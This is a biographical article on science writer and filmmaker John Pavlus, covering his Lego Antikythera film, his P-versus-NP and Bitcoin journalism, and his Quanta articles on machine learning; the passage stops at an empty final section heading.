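# John Pavlus: Career of a Science Writer and Filmmaker Who Covers AI

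## Who is John Pavlus, and how did he start making films about science?

John Pavlus is an American science writer and filmmaker who lives in Portland, Oregon. He is a contributing writer for Quanta Magazine and appears on *The Quanta Podcast*. Most of his articles for the magazine since 2017 are about machine learning and artificial intelligence (AI). He trained as a filmmaker and has no science degree. He worked in science television, then made short films about science and technology through his own studio, Small Mammal, while also writing for magazines.

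Quanta is an online magazine about mathematics and basic science. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of research in those fields, launched it in 2012. According to Quanta Magazine's *About Quanta*, its reporters focus on mathematics, theoretical physics, theoretical computer science and the basic life sciences because other news organisations already cover health, technology and engineering well. The foundation pays for the magazine but has no say over its editorial decisions. In *New Quanta Magazine Website Launched* (2017), the foundation says this arrangement lets Quanta cover pure science at a depth that few mainstream publications can afford.

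A few technical terms recur in his later work. Machine learning means building software that improves at a task from examples or trial and error, instead of following hand-written rules. A neural network is a machine-learning system made of many simple connected units, and training it means adjusting the strengths of the connections. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models.

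### Film school and television

Pavlus gave the fullest account of how he started in an interview with Carin Bondar, a biologist and filmmaker. It appeared as *Using nudibranch neurons to promote an ipad app* on PsiVid, a blog on Scientific American's network. They spoke in the summer or early autumn of 2011. Pavlus talks about the last Space Shuttle mission, which flew that July, and *Nudibranchs and Neurons* (2011), a post on another blog on the network, reposted one of the films from the interview on 28 September.

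He told Bondar that he went to film school at Ithaca College and had no formal training in science or science communication. He wasn't sure that either was necessary. He thought curiosity mattered more, and he traced his own to watching NOVA, the American public-television science series, and reading popular books on chaos theory and quantum mechanics as a child.

His early jobs were in television, as an associate producer. The published interview lists the productions as "National Geographic Explorer, NOVA, Science Now and the Science Channel". "NOVA, Science Now" is probably a single title, NOVA scienceNOW, which was a magazine-style companion to NOVA on public television, so it is unclear whether he also worked on NOVA itself. Tubefilter's *Science and Screencasting Evolve with 'The Monitor'* (2008), a trade-press article from a few years before the interview, calls him a "writer/director"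 for National Geographic, NOVA and Wired, but the journalist could easily have shortened NOVA scienceNOW to NOVA. The article also gives him a more senior job than he later claimed, and his own account is safer to follow.

### Scientific American, client or employer?

Pavlus told Bondar that Scientific American was his "first client". He created two video series for the magazine and covered CES, the annual consumer-electronics show.

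One series was Instant Egghead, a set of short explainer videos that continued after his involvement ended. Eric R. Olson, who produced it after a relaunch in 2012, describes the later format in *Instant Egghead Cracks Up*. In each episode, an editor or contributor answers one question, such as what herd immunity is or how astronomers detect planets around other stars.

The other series, The Monitor, was a weekly news show that Pavlus created with Christopher Mims, who had a degree in neuroscience and behavioural biology. Pavlus and Christie Nicholson took turns hosting. Viewers mostly saw a computer screen, where graphs, pictures and video clips appeared in time with the host's commentary. Pavlus told Tubefilter that he was aiming at web-savvy viewers who weren't used to seeing science treated in an entertaining or edgy way, and that story ideas came from Digg, a site where users voted links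 up and down, as often as from journals. Its topics included turning carbon emissions into plastic, talking Neanderthals and killer robots.

Scientific American's *Antikythera mechanism*, an interview with Pavlus about a later film, includes a joking aside that he "used to work for" the magazine. Taken literally, that would make him a former employee, but the evidence favours his own description of the magazine as a client. No source records a staff job, and Tubefilter, writing while the show was running, identified Pavlus and Mims as members of Small Mammal Productions, which suggests that an outside company made the programme. The post that launched the show, *Facebook Sociology and Dog Bark Translations on This Week's 'The Monitor'*, bills the two hosts as "SciAm correspondents", and someone at the magazine could reasonably say that he had worked there because he presented its news every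 week.

### How Small Mammal worked

The studio is called Small Mammal Productions in 2008 and Small Mammal Films in Bondar's interview, and by 2011 it seems to have been mostly Pavlus himself. He called it "my creative studio" in Uses This' *John Pavlus*, an interview for a website that asks people about their tools. He edited on a laptop from 2007 and hired specialists with better equipment for work it couldn't handle. He tracked his hours and sent invoices with a web app for freelancers. He edited at a standing desk and wrote in an easy chair, with a large whiteboard opposite both that collaborators could see over video chat.

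Pavlus made short web videos on commission. His clients included Condé Nast, NPR, Slate, Nature Publishing Group and The New York Times Magazine, according to a biography attached to his article *Ditch Your Lame PowerPoint And Try These Apps Instead*. He also earned a living as a journalist covering science, technology and design, and he told Bondar that having two incomes let him be choosier about which video projects he took on.

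He applied the same reasoning in his advice to people starting out. He said that anyone who wants to make films about science should make those, rather than films about hamburgers or used cars while waiting for something better, because "whatever you do tends to make more of itself." He also recommended small budgets, which in his experience brought less micromanagement from clients and more creative freedom, and gave Scientific American as the example.

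Bondar reports that Pavlus found pixel-perfect scientific renderings boring and weightless. He preferred physical processes and visual metaphors from the real world, and he watched indie music videos and old industrial films when he needed ideas.

### The Lego computer

Pavlus's film about a machine made of Lego shows these preferences most clearly. He called it his "greatest hit" in the Uses This interview.

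Its subject is the Antikythera mechanism, a geared bronze calculator that Greek craftsmen made around 100 BC or somewhat earlier. It came out of a shipwreck in 1901, badly corroded, and researchers needed another century and CT scans to work out how it functioned. Among other things, it predicted eclipses. *Building an Ancient Greek "Computer" out of Lego* (Welsh, 2010) quotes the rule behind the predictions: eclipses tend to repeat after 18 years, 11 days and 8 hours. After a solar eclipse at 10 a.m., a similar one is likely 18 years and 11 days later at 6 p.m. A machine that turns its dials at the right relative speeds can therefore continue the pattern for as long as someone turns the crank.

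Adam Rutherford, an editor at Nature, asked Andrew Carol whether this could be done in Lego. Carol, who wrote software for Apple, had already built a Lego version of Charles Babbage's difference engine, a mechanical calculator. He started on the new machine in late 2009, according to Make's *Made On Earth*, and went through two prototypes and about $500 worth of parts. The finished device used around 1,500 pieces and 110 gears and took him about 30 days to build.

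He needed far more gears than the Greeks did, and the reason is arithmetic. The eclipse cycle lasts 223 lunar months. The Greek maker could simply cut a wheel with 223 teeth, as Archaeology's *Lego Antikythera Mechanism* explains, while Carol had only the gears that Lego sells. Meshed gears multiply and divide by their numbers of teeth, and 223 is a prime number, so no chain of small stock gears can reach it by multiplication alone. Carol split the calculation among modules that each did part of the sum, then combined their results with seven differentials, assemblies that add or subtract two rotations. He also put in extra dials for the decade and the year, so that a modern reader could use the answer. The Mac Observer's *Apple Engineer Recreates Antikythera Mechanism with Legos* has his example: turn the crank, read the dials, and see that there will be a solar eclipse in April 2024. (There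 was one.)

Pavlus said the machine was accurate to within two hours for a century or two ahead. Archaeology puts the error at up to 24 hours, compared with 12 for the original. The larger figure is more believable because it comes with an explanation. One of the Greek gears sped up and slowed down to imitate the moon's uneven motion, and Carol's version apparently had nothing equivalent.

Accounts of who ordered the film also differ, though most are compatible. Rutherford, a friend who had worked with Pavlus on earlier videos for Nature, approached him and asked for several concepts. The video group at Nature Publishing Group, then Scientific American's parent company, commissioned the work. Digital Science, a new technology division of Macmillan, sponsored it, according to Nature Video's caption as reproduced in World History Encyclopedia's *Lego Antikythera Mechanism* (2014). The Mac Observer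 reported that Pavlus shot the film as part of an article for Fast Company, probably confusing the film with an article he did write for that magazine.

Rutherford's team picked a concept based on "exploded view" engineering drawings, in which the parts of a device float apart in mid-air to show how they fit together. Pavlus chose stop-motion over computer graphics, the obvious method. In stop-motion, an animator moves real objects slightly between photographs. He told Scientific American that he wanted the pictures to have weight and texture, and that computer imagery would have looked abstract and phony.

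The crew shot most of the animation "on twos", holding each position for two frames of film, so they needed 12 positions a second instead of 24. This halved the labour but still required 720 set-ups for every minute on screen. It also made the movement slightly jerky, which Pavlus liked because the handmade look suited Carol's way of working. *Fantastic Mr. Fox* and the Wallace and Gromit films used the same technique.

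Pavlus built the film's plot around one calculation. The machine starts turning, flies apart, and comes back together while it keeps computing. The camera follows the motion from module to module until the dials stop on the date of a future eclipse. Pavlus insisted that this date be real, so the animator, Misha Klein, had to keep every gear in its correct position from one photograph to the next. The dials stop where they would have if someone had simply turned the crank. Live-action shots at the beginning and end show the lights and camera rig used to make the film.

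Pavlus had never directed animation. Planning took most of the spring and summer of 2010. In September he, Klein and Carol spent a week on a set in Portland, where they filmed the live action and solved mechanical problems. He said some of the best shots came from all three working on a problem together. He then went home to New York and directed the stop-motion for about six weeks through daily phone calls and video updates. Editing and finishing took a few more weeks. The project took "all of 2010", he said. The film runs two minutes and 57 seconds in the Wikimedia Commons copy, *Lego Antikythera Mechanism* (2015). It later won a best science video contest run by Nature Network, the blogging arm of the journal *Nature*, according to GOOD's *Lego Video*.

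### Other commissions

Some of the restraint in these films came from Robert Krulwich, a correspondent on NPR's science desk. The desk paired him with Pavlus after seeing The Monitor, and Krulwich wanted to "fly into" a very high-resolution Hubble Space Telescope image. Pavlus planned to load the film with flashy effects like those in his news show, but Krulwich, he told Bondar, "knew better" and made him keep it simple. Zooming into a flat photograph didn't feel like flight, so Pavlus made the frame bank and roll as if a pilot were steering it, which was enough to give the picture apparent depth.

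The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, hired Pavlus to promote the iPad edition of its magazine. The institute suggested featuring Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for work on learning and memory in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Pavlus thought that app demonstrations were "dull as dirt". Kandel had never used the app, so for the advertisement, *Life is Learning*, Pavlus filmed him learning to use it, unscripted, and cut in shots of the slugs.

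Pavlus made a short film about entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, for the technology site Ars Technica, using no special equipment. The actors performed everything backwards and he reversed the footage, so that torn paper and broken glass appeared to become whole again. He made his Shuttle tribute, *STS Requiem*, without a client, and built it around a peeling mural of the Columbia astronauts in his Brooklyn neighbourhood.

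He also worked for organisations outside publishing and broadcasting. In 2011 he was preparing a film for the software company Autodesk to interest young engineers in how energy is used, and many years later he wrote a commissioned white paper on AI agents. The Simons Foundation hired him at least twice for work outside Quanta. In 2015 it published his essay "The Pleasure (and Necessity) of Finding Things Out", which argues for research without a predictable use. The Science Philanthropy Alliance recommends the essay to its readers and says its examples range from quantum electrodynamics to number theory.

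The second job was a film for Science Sandbox, a programme the foundation had recently started for people who don't think of themselves as science enthusiasts. The foundation wanted the film to show that anyone can think like a scientist. Pavlus worked with a creative agency, The Article Group, and is credited with the concept, design and direction of the Simons Foundation's *Let's Go Tardigrading* (2017). He chose the tardigrade as a mascot. This microscopic animal lives in puddles and soil, survives extreme heat and cold, and has lasted more than 500 million years with, in the script's words, "enough brains" and "plenty of guts". He used no set this time. He assembled the film from motion graphics, stock images and borrowed footage, and set it to a French pop song he had heard in a 1966 Jean-Luc Godard film.

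## What did he write about before machine learning?

Pavlus also started out in print by writing about film. The website of The Independent, a magazine about independent film, carries two of his articles. "Chaos Below Canal" appears to be about New York City, and the other is about the "Film Brats", the young American directors who became prominent in the 1970s. A note from the magazine describes him as a freelance writer in Brooklyn whose work had appeared in Salon and American Cinematographer, and it is the only evidence that he wrote for either. The articles are undated but probably older than The Monitor, his 2008 news show for Scientific American, because a later note would likely have mentioned his science work.

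Two subjects recur in his later magazine journalism: the limits of computing and the design of everyday technology.

### P versus NP

On 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a mathematician at HP Labs, emailed other researchers a 103-page document in which he claimed to settle P versus NP, the most important open question in computer science. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. According to MIT News' *3 questions*, Scott Aaronson, who studied such questions at MIT, glanced over the proof and bet his house that it was wrong.

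Pavlus interviewed Aaronson for an explainer in MIT Technology Review that month, "What does 'P vs. NP' mean for the rest of us?" Boing Boing's *Inside everybody's favorite million-dollar math proof* recommended the article and reprinted two paragraphs. The excerpt contrasts problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time with problems whose solutions might take billions of years to find but are easy to check. If the two classes are the same, every problem in the second has a hidden shortcut. If they aren't, Pavlus writes, computers will stay "fundamentally and permanently limited". He adds that experience strongly favours the second possibility but that nobody has proved it. Deolalikar's attempted proof was already doing badly under scrutiny when Boing Boing published its post.

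Pavlus returned to the question at greater length in "Machines of the Infinite", a feature in the September 2012 issue of Scientific American. The online version is titled "Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions".

Its subject is computational complexity, the study of which problems computers can solve with reasonable time and memory. A problem is in P, for polynomial time, if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square. Pavlus's example is ticking items off a grocery list, which takes longer as the list grows but never becomes unmanageable. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. His example is a jigsaw puzzle, which may take hours to put together, although anyone can see at a glance that a finished one is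 right. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

### How he tells the story

The article opens with the last letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had cancer, in March 1956. Gödel wondered how long a hypothetical machine would need to solve a certain kind of problem. If such a machine existed, he wrote, it could take over all of a mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions. Von Neumann died within a year and never replied. Pavlus admits that Gödel's description of the problem is "utterly unintelligible to nonmathematicians". He uses the letter to show why the problem matters and the jigsaw puzzle to explain it.

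Pavlus then turns to Berkeley in the autumn of 1975, where two graduate students, Michael Sipser and Leonard Adleman, bet an ounce of pure gold on whether someone would solve the P versus NP question by the end of the century. Sipser said someone would, and he expected the answer to be that P and NP differ. Proving that no shortcut exists is hard, but Gödel had already proved something comparable about the limits of mathematics, and 25 years seemed long enough.

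Adleman was less confident because of a discovery Stephen Cook had made four years earlier. Cook showed that some NP problems are "NP-complete", which means that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Richard Karp, one of Adleman's mentors, soon showed that 21 classic problems were NP-complete, and other researchers added hundreds more, including scheduling flights, packing boxes into a truck and solving Sudoku. Researchers could look for a fast method in any of these problems, but nobody had found one.

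Pavlus also credits Cook with proving that every P problem is in NP, but Cook's advance was NP-completeness. It is trivial that every P problem is in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check a proposed answer by solving it again.

To show why these problems are so hard, Pavlus uses the travelling salesman problem, asking the reader to plan the shortest backpacking trip through a number of European cities. With five cities there are 12 possible routes, and with ten there are more than 180,000. He doesn't derive these numbers, but they follow if the trip ends where it began. From a fixed starting city, the other four can be visited in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. That counts each loop twice, once in each direction, so there are 12 routes. The same calculation gives 181,440 routes for ten cities and about 7 × 10<sup>79</sup> for 60. Pavlus says the number for 60 cities is larger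 than the number of atoms in the known universe, but common estimates of the number of atoms are around 10<sup>80</sup>, so the two are roughly equal.

He overstates the difficulty when he writes that no general method works better than trying every route. In 1962 Karp and Michael Held published a method that finds the best way through each small group of cities and reuses those results for larger groups. For 60 cities it would need around 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> steps, vastly fewer than trying every route. But the number of steps still more than doubles with each extra city, so the method isn't fast enough to show that the problem is in P.

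Pavlus also uses the bet in his ending. The year 2000 passed without a proof, and Sipser mailed Adleman the gold. By then Adleman had profited from his pessimism in another way, by inventing RSA encryption with two colleagues. RSA depends on a problem that seems hard to solve and easy to check. Pavlus closes by suggesting that P versus NP is itself like an NP problem, since people can only keep searching for the answer but will know it when they see it.

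### Nature and "good enough" answers

In the article, Pavlus asks whether nature can solve problems that computers can't. Aaronson had tested one such claim with soap bubbles. A soap film between pegs tends to settle into a shape with a small total length, so it might seem able to find the shortest network connecting a set of points. This is the Steiner tree problem, which is NP-complete. The bubbles found perfect answers in a few small cases but failed on larger ones. Adleman's attempt to compute with DNA strands had the same limitation.

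Quantum computers are a harder case because Peter Shor proved in 1994 that one could break modern encryption by factoring large numbers, and his method works for numbers of any size. But factoring is almost certainly not NP-complete, so a fast way to do it wouldn't give us a fast way to solve the other problems. Aaronson told Pavlus that physicists would have declared "P does not equal NP" a law of nature long ago, but he also acknowledged that failed experiments can't replace a proof.

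Pavlus's other answer is that living things and computers often don't need the best solution. The evolutionary neurobiologist Mark Changizi told him that finding the ideal wiring for a brain is one of these hard problems, and that real neurons come within 3 percent of the optimum. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, said Google avoids NP problems altogether because its users care more about speed than perfection. If a problem would take too long to solve, the company changes it into an easier one or leaves it alone.

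Pavlus gives Google's self-driving cars and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as examples of useful approximation. Both used machine learning, but he doesn't discuss how they learned from data. In 2012 he was interested in what any computer could do, however its programmers built it.

P versus NP is still open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including every possible neural network, and he sees no good way to do that. A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months, and that other problems once looked just as hopeless. Sipser, in Pavlus's article, was also more hopeful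 than Fortnow and still worked on the problem now and then.

Fortnow also points out that even if P equals NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, which qualifies both of Pavlus's articles. In that case, the "mechanical oracles" that Pavlus describes in Scientific American would exist only in theory.

Two anthologies reprinted "Machines of the Infinite". Open Library's contents list for *The best American science and nature writing 2013* (2013) includes it among 27 pieces, seven of them from Scientific American. Mircea Pitici, who holds a doctorate in mathematics education, chose it for *The Best Writing on Mathematics 2013* (Pitici, 2014, p. 67), which also has essays by the mathematician Terence Tao and the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Pavlus has no science degree, so it is notable that an editor from the field, and not only the editors of a general series, picked his article.

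### Robots, chips and Bitcoin

His author page at Scientific American lists 24 articles, including features and short items on a plant-eating robot, the difficulty of building walking robots, the search for new kinds of computer chip, and satellites for quantum cryptography. He also wrote about sleep, placebos and the mathematician Ken Ono, and reviewed books for Scientific American's psychology magazine, Scientific American Mind.

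His guide to Bitcoin appeared in Scientific American in January 2018, after he had begun writing for Quanta. A library catalogue lists *The World Bitcoin Created* (Pavlus, 2018) on pages 32 to 37 of that month's issue. The web version, *A Guide to the World Bitcoin Created*, combines a short introduction with a glossary.

Pavlus begins with the problem that Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, set out to solve. Digital money is easy to copy, so someone has to stop people from spending it twice. Banks normally do this by keeping the accounts. With Bitcoin, thousands of computers each hold a copy of the same public list of transactions, so a false entry in one copy stands out against the others. New transactions go onto the list in blocks about every ten minutes.

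The computers compete to add each block by searching at random for the solution to a mathematical puzzle. The puzzle relies on hashing, a procedure that turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing even one bit of the data produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the data. The winner receives new bitcoins. Pavlus points out that winning takes no skill and that more computing power just allows more guesses. He doesn't mention P versus NP here, but the puzzle resembles his jigsaw in that a solution is very hard to find, yet the other computers can check it at once.

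He trusts the technology too much when he describes Bitcoin's list as "hackable by no one", since anyone who controlled most of the network's computing power could rewrite recent entries. He is more careful about the business around it, quoting Emin Gün Sirer, a blockchain researcher at Cornell University, who found the core technology fascinating but warned of "a lot of hokum".

### Design and interfaces

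Pavlus's other main subject was how people use technology. On his author page at MIT Technology Review, he says he covers science, technology and design, or "the ways people make things make sense."

The page lists ten articles from April 2013 to November 2015, most of them about interfaces. Six appeared within eight days in spring 2013, covering typing on touch screens, gesture controls, a Yahoo weather app, a dashboard for bloggers, a Twitter toolkit for connecting objects to the internet, and the terms of service people might one day have to accept for a brain implant or headset. Some of the headlines are blunt, such as "Ghost's Blogging Dashboard Doesn't Need to Exist", while the one about Yahoo's app praises it for having no "cool" interactions. Editors often write headlines, but these two suit Pavlus, who also preferred simple effects in his films.

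The later articles are more about hardware. He wrote about wearable devices that create the illusion of a push or pull (July 2014), how people would use the Apple Watch (February 2015), and a system that lets someone feel a punch in virtual reality (November 2015).

It is harder to tell what Pavlus wrote for Co.Design, Fast Company's design site, which his MIT Technology Review profile mentions. Brandknew, which republishes articles on design and marketing, has several of his, including one about a Dutch file-sharing company and one about a web version of Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. These would suit Co.Design, and some may have first appeared there.

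Biographical notes are also the only evidence that he wrote for several other outlets. His Scientific American note lists Bloomberg Businessweek, and his other notes list Wired, New York and BBC Future, all without titles or dates, so it is unclear what he wrote for them or when.

### Trying out Skype's translator

Pavlus's earliest known article about a product based on machine learning is "Something Lost in Skype Translation", which MIT Technology Review published on 15 January 2015. Brandknew has an undated piece by him that seems to be about Google's artificial voices and may be older.

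Microsoft had released a test version of Skype Translator the month before. The company told Fortune (2014) that the software used machine learning and would therefore improve as more people used it. During a call, it recognised what one person said, translated it, and read the translation aloud to the other in a synthetic male or female voice. According to a Skype fact sheet, spoken translation was at first available only for English and Spanish.

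A blogger's excerpt, *Skype Translator Review* (2015), is almost certainly from the same article under another headline. It doesn't name the reviewer, but it comes from an MIT Technology Review article on the same product, and the blogger posted it one day after the article's date on Pavlus's author page. The reviewer tried the translator in a real conversation and found it impressively fast and accurate, although it missed some of the "um"s, "ah"s and repeated words it was supposed to remove before translating.

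The reviewer was more doubtful about meaning. Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics and computer science at Stanford University, pointed out that even software that converts British English into American English has to use context to determine whether "football" means soccer or the American game.

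## How did machine learning enter his work for Quanta?

Eight months after the Skype article, Pavlus published his first piece in Quanta, which had nothing to do with machine learning. His Quanta author page lists 17 articles from September 2015 to July 2021. Twelve are about AI, four aren't, and an interview with the computer scientist Leslie Valiant could count either way. All twelve AI articles are among the 14 published from September 2017 onwards.

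### Complexity, Valiant and Ono

The first article, Quanta Magazine's *A New Map Traces the Limits of Computation* (2015), returned to computational complexity, the subject of "Machines of the Infinite". The article covers edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another, which is useful for comparing DNA. The usual method works through both strings step by step, so doubling their lengths roughly quadruples the work. Researchers had looked for a better method for more than 40 years. Two computer scientists at MIT had now proved that none exists, but Slashdot's *Tracing the Limits of Computation* (2015) notes that the proof depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, which was itself unproven. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no method for solving certain logic puzzles is much faster than trying every combination.

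The second is a question-and-answer interview with Valiant, Quanta Magazine's *Searching for the Algorithms Underlying Life* (2016). Valiant won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for a 1984 theory that defines what it means for a machine to learn. In his "probably approximately correct" model, a learner sees random examples that follow a hidden rule and must guess it. The learner succeeds if there is, say, at least a 99 percent chance that its guess will be right about at least 95 percent of new examples. A stricter target may require more examples and more computing time, but both must grow no faster than polynomially, the same standard of efficiency that defines P.

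Pavlus leaves out this mathematics. Very little of the conversation is about software, though almost all of it is about learning. Valiant wanted a single theory for individual learning and biological evolution. He called a learning algorithm that can run on anything that interacts with its surroundings, including a species, an "ecorithm". Pavlus asked whether solar systems or crystals learn too. Valiant said no, because learning requires a minimum amount of computation and has to make the system more effective. He thought machines would struggle most with knowledge nobody writes down, such as what happens when someone squeezes a paper cup of hot coffee.

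Pavlus also asked Valiant about superintelligence. He wanted to know whether, if intelligence comes from an algorithm interacting with its environment, people should be as careful about where they deploy AI as about how they program it. Valiant granted the point but wasn't very worried, because he expected people to understand machine intelligence as well as they understand explosives.

Valiant came to machine learning from complexity theory, but Pavlus doesn't describe taking that path himself. His next Quanta article was an interview with the mathematician Ken Ono, who had found inspiration in the life of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematical genius who dropped out of college twice. Pavlus then published nothing in Quanta for 16 months.

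### Software that plays Super Mario

In September 2017, Quanta Magazine published "Clever Machines Learn How to Be Curious", his first article there entirely about AI. Pulkit Agrawal, Deepak Pathak and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted software to learn the video game Super Mario Bros. without being told the score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program earns points when it does what its designers want, and it repeats whatever earns more. Agrawal objected that "in the real world, there are no points."

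The Berkeley program predicted what the game would look like a few frames later, and its reward grew with the size of its error. Pressing "down" never did anything, so the program soon predicted the result perfectly and earned no reward. Jumping and moving right kept producing results it hadn't predicted, and within seconds Mario was hopping to the right.

In a simple version of this idea, a program that seeks surprise could watch television static forever, because static is always unpredictable. The researchers avoided this by having the program predict only those features of the game that could affect it or that it could affect. The program still got only about halfway through the first level, where crossing a gap took 15 or 16 exact actions in a row. It died there every time, so the deaths became predictable and the reward for going on disappeared.

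The article was the first in Quanta Magazine's three-part series *Wired to Learn*. Pavlus's author page doesn't list the other two parts, so his editors may have had as much to do with the change of subject as he did. Eight days later, he titled an issue of his newsletter, Curious For A Living, "My Machine-Learning Season ※ Transitions", which sounds more like a temporary focus than a permanent move.

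Pavlus had already covered intrinsic motivation, the psychological term for reward that comes from within, in "Why We Love the Games That Enrage Us Most" for Scientific American. The magazine seems to list his articles from newest to oldest, which would date this one to 2016 or earlier. Its subject is much closer to the Mario article than complexity theory is, which suggests an older connection, although this is also an inference. The same list order would make a short AI item, "Computers Now Recognize Patterns Better Than Humans Can", older than the Bitcoin guide of January 2018, so he may have covered AI there before he did for Quanta.

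He published nothing in Quanta in 2018. The steady run of AI articles begins in January 2019.

### Looking inside a neural network

Pavlus interviewed Been Kim, a research scientist at Google Brain, for Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019). A neural network could give a correct answer without anyone, including experts, knowing what the answer was based on, although Valiant had expected people to understand the intelligence they put into machines. The interview was about a method for finding out what a network based its answers on.

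Kim's method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works on existing networks. Suppose a network classifies images of cells as cancerous, and a doctor wants to know whether it relies on fused glands, a sign that doctors look for. The doctor collects about 20 pictures of fused glands and runs them through the network. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates these pictures from random ones, then tests whether a small push in that direction makes the network more likely to classify an image as cancerous. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of cancer images for which the push raises that probability, although Kim described it to Pavlus as how much the probability rises. A statistical check excludes any concept that has no more effect than a random direction.

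The method can also expose mistakes. If "blue" gets a high score, the network may be relying on a tint in the images that has nothing to do with cancer. But someone has to think of testing for blue, so Pavlus asked what happens when people don't know what to test. Kim said her team was working on a version that finds concepts automatically, although doctors usually had plenty of their own. He also asked why companies didn't build understandable systems in the first place. Kim answered that Google already had many models in use and nobody was going to replace them all.

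On her home page, Kim recommends the article as "a great description of what I do and why." That counts in its favour, though an edited interview consists largely of the subject's own words.

### BERT and the reading test

For his next long article on AI, Pavlus asked whether computers had begun to understand language or had just become better at tests. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019) follows GLUE, a benchmark that Sam Bowman of New York University and his collaborators introduced in April 2018. Its nine tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best system scored 69 out of 100, but OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 in June and Google's BERT reached 80.5 in October. By July 2019 the top score was 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people, according to *SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper that introduced a harder replacement.

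Pavlus explains BERT as a recipe with three ingredients. The first is pretraining, in which a network learns from a large amount of ordinary text before anyone trains it for a particular task. The second is attention, which gives some words more weight than others and so connects words that are far apart in a sentence. Pavlus interviewed Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, who helped develop it. The third is reading in both directions, in which the network fills in a missing word using the text on either side. Pavlus compares the result to a ready-made pie crust, which other researchers could fill by training the network further on their own tasks.

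In one experiment described in the article, two researchers in Taiwan gave BERT a test in which it had to choose the unstated assumption behind an argument. It scored 77 percent, close to the 80 percent that untrained people average. But in the training data, picking the option with the word "not" gave the right answer 61 percent of the time. When the researchers removed patterns like this, BERT's score fell to 53 percent, about the same as guessing.

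The people he interviewed drew different conclusions. Tal Linzen, a computational linguist at Johns Hopkins University, had found similar shortcuts in some of the GLUE tasks and wanted to know how much of the models' success was real understanding. Bowman accepted that the shortcuts existed but still thought BERT had learned "something substantial about language". Pavlus left the matter open in the article but was blunter in his newsletter, Curious For Living, where he wrote "BERT can't read. Not really" and said he had spent two months on the research (*Y Kant AI Read?*, 2019).

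### Common sense

One of his sources for the BERT article, Yejin Choi of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, became the main figure in Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* (2020). The article is about whether software could make inferences so obvious that people don't notice making them. Pavlus gives the example of a man who goes to a restaurant, orders a steak and leaves a big tip. Everyone knows that he ate the steak, but the story doesn't mention eating. When the computer scientist Ray Mooney pointed this out, Pavlus didn't believe it at first.

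Researchers had tried writing common-sense knowledge down. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, had collected more than 25 million assertions but had little influence on the field. Common-sense rules have endless exceptions, and fixed definitions fail when a waiter asks a diner, "Are you still working on that?", where "working on" means eating. Neural networks handled loose language better but made absurd mistakes. When Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a sentence about dropping matches on logs that broke off at "start a", it added "ick".

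Choi's group combined the two approaches. They built a collection of everyday knowledge called Atomic and used it to give a language model extra training. The resulting system, COMET, could generate guesses about events that weren't in the collection. Human judges found 77.5 percent of these guesses plausible, compared with 86 percent of entries that people had written. Pavlus tried COMET at Choi's lab in Seattle with a deliberately ungrammatical sentence, "Daddy goed to work." One of COMET's guesses was that Daddy wanted to make money. Choi said Cyc would have failed unless someone had entered by hand that "goed" means "went".

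Marcus objected that COMET guessed well but not consistently, and that statistics weren't understanding. The judges' scores can't settle this, because plausible answers may still contradict one another. Choi agreed that COMET relied on surface patterns but thought that richer patterns would improve it. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, whom Pavlus interviewed again in 2024, said that "the word 'apple' is not an apple" and that any link between words and things was missing.

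### Same or different

In Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* (2021), Pavlus asked whether convolutional neural networks, then the dominant kind for images, could learn the concept of sameness. Small children can tell whether two things are the same, but the networks in the article failed at this task. They detect simple features such as bright lines and combine them, layer by layer, into more complex ones. Sameness isn't a feature of this kind, because two blue triangles and two red circles are both matching pairs even though the pairs differ in shape and color.

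In 2018 Matthew Ricci of Brown University and two collaborators trained a network on pairs of irregular outlines. It was right up to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but it got much worse when they enlarged the shapes or moved them apart. Christina Funke and Judy Borowski of the University of Tübingen got above 90 percent by using 50 layers instead of six. They didn't test their network on other kinds of images, so it might not have learned the general idea. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol ran that kind of test in 2021. Drawing the outlines two pixels thick instead of one often dropped a network's accuracy from nearly perfect to barely better than chance.

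Puebla concluded that these networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Funke agreed that they hadn't yet learned the concept but warned against claiming that they couldn't. Adam Santoro of DeepMind pointed to a mathematical proof that neural networks can approximate any function. But the proof only guarantees that a suitable network exists, and Santoro accepted that researchers still had to find training conditions that would produce it.

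Far more capable systems have since replaced the ones in these articles. Quanta's summary of another Pavlus article, from July 2026, says the idea that AI can reason is "more intuitive than ever" but the science is "far from settled".

### Science, interviews and mathematics

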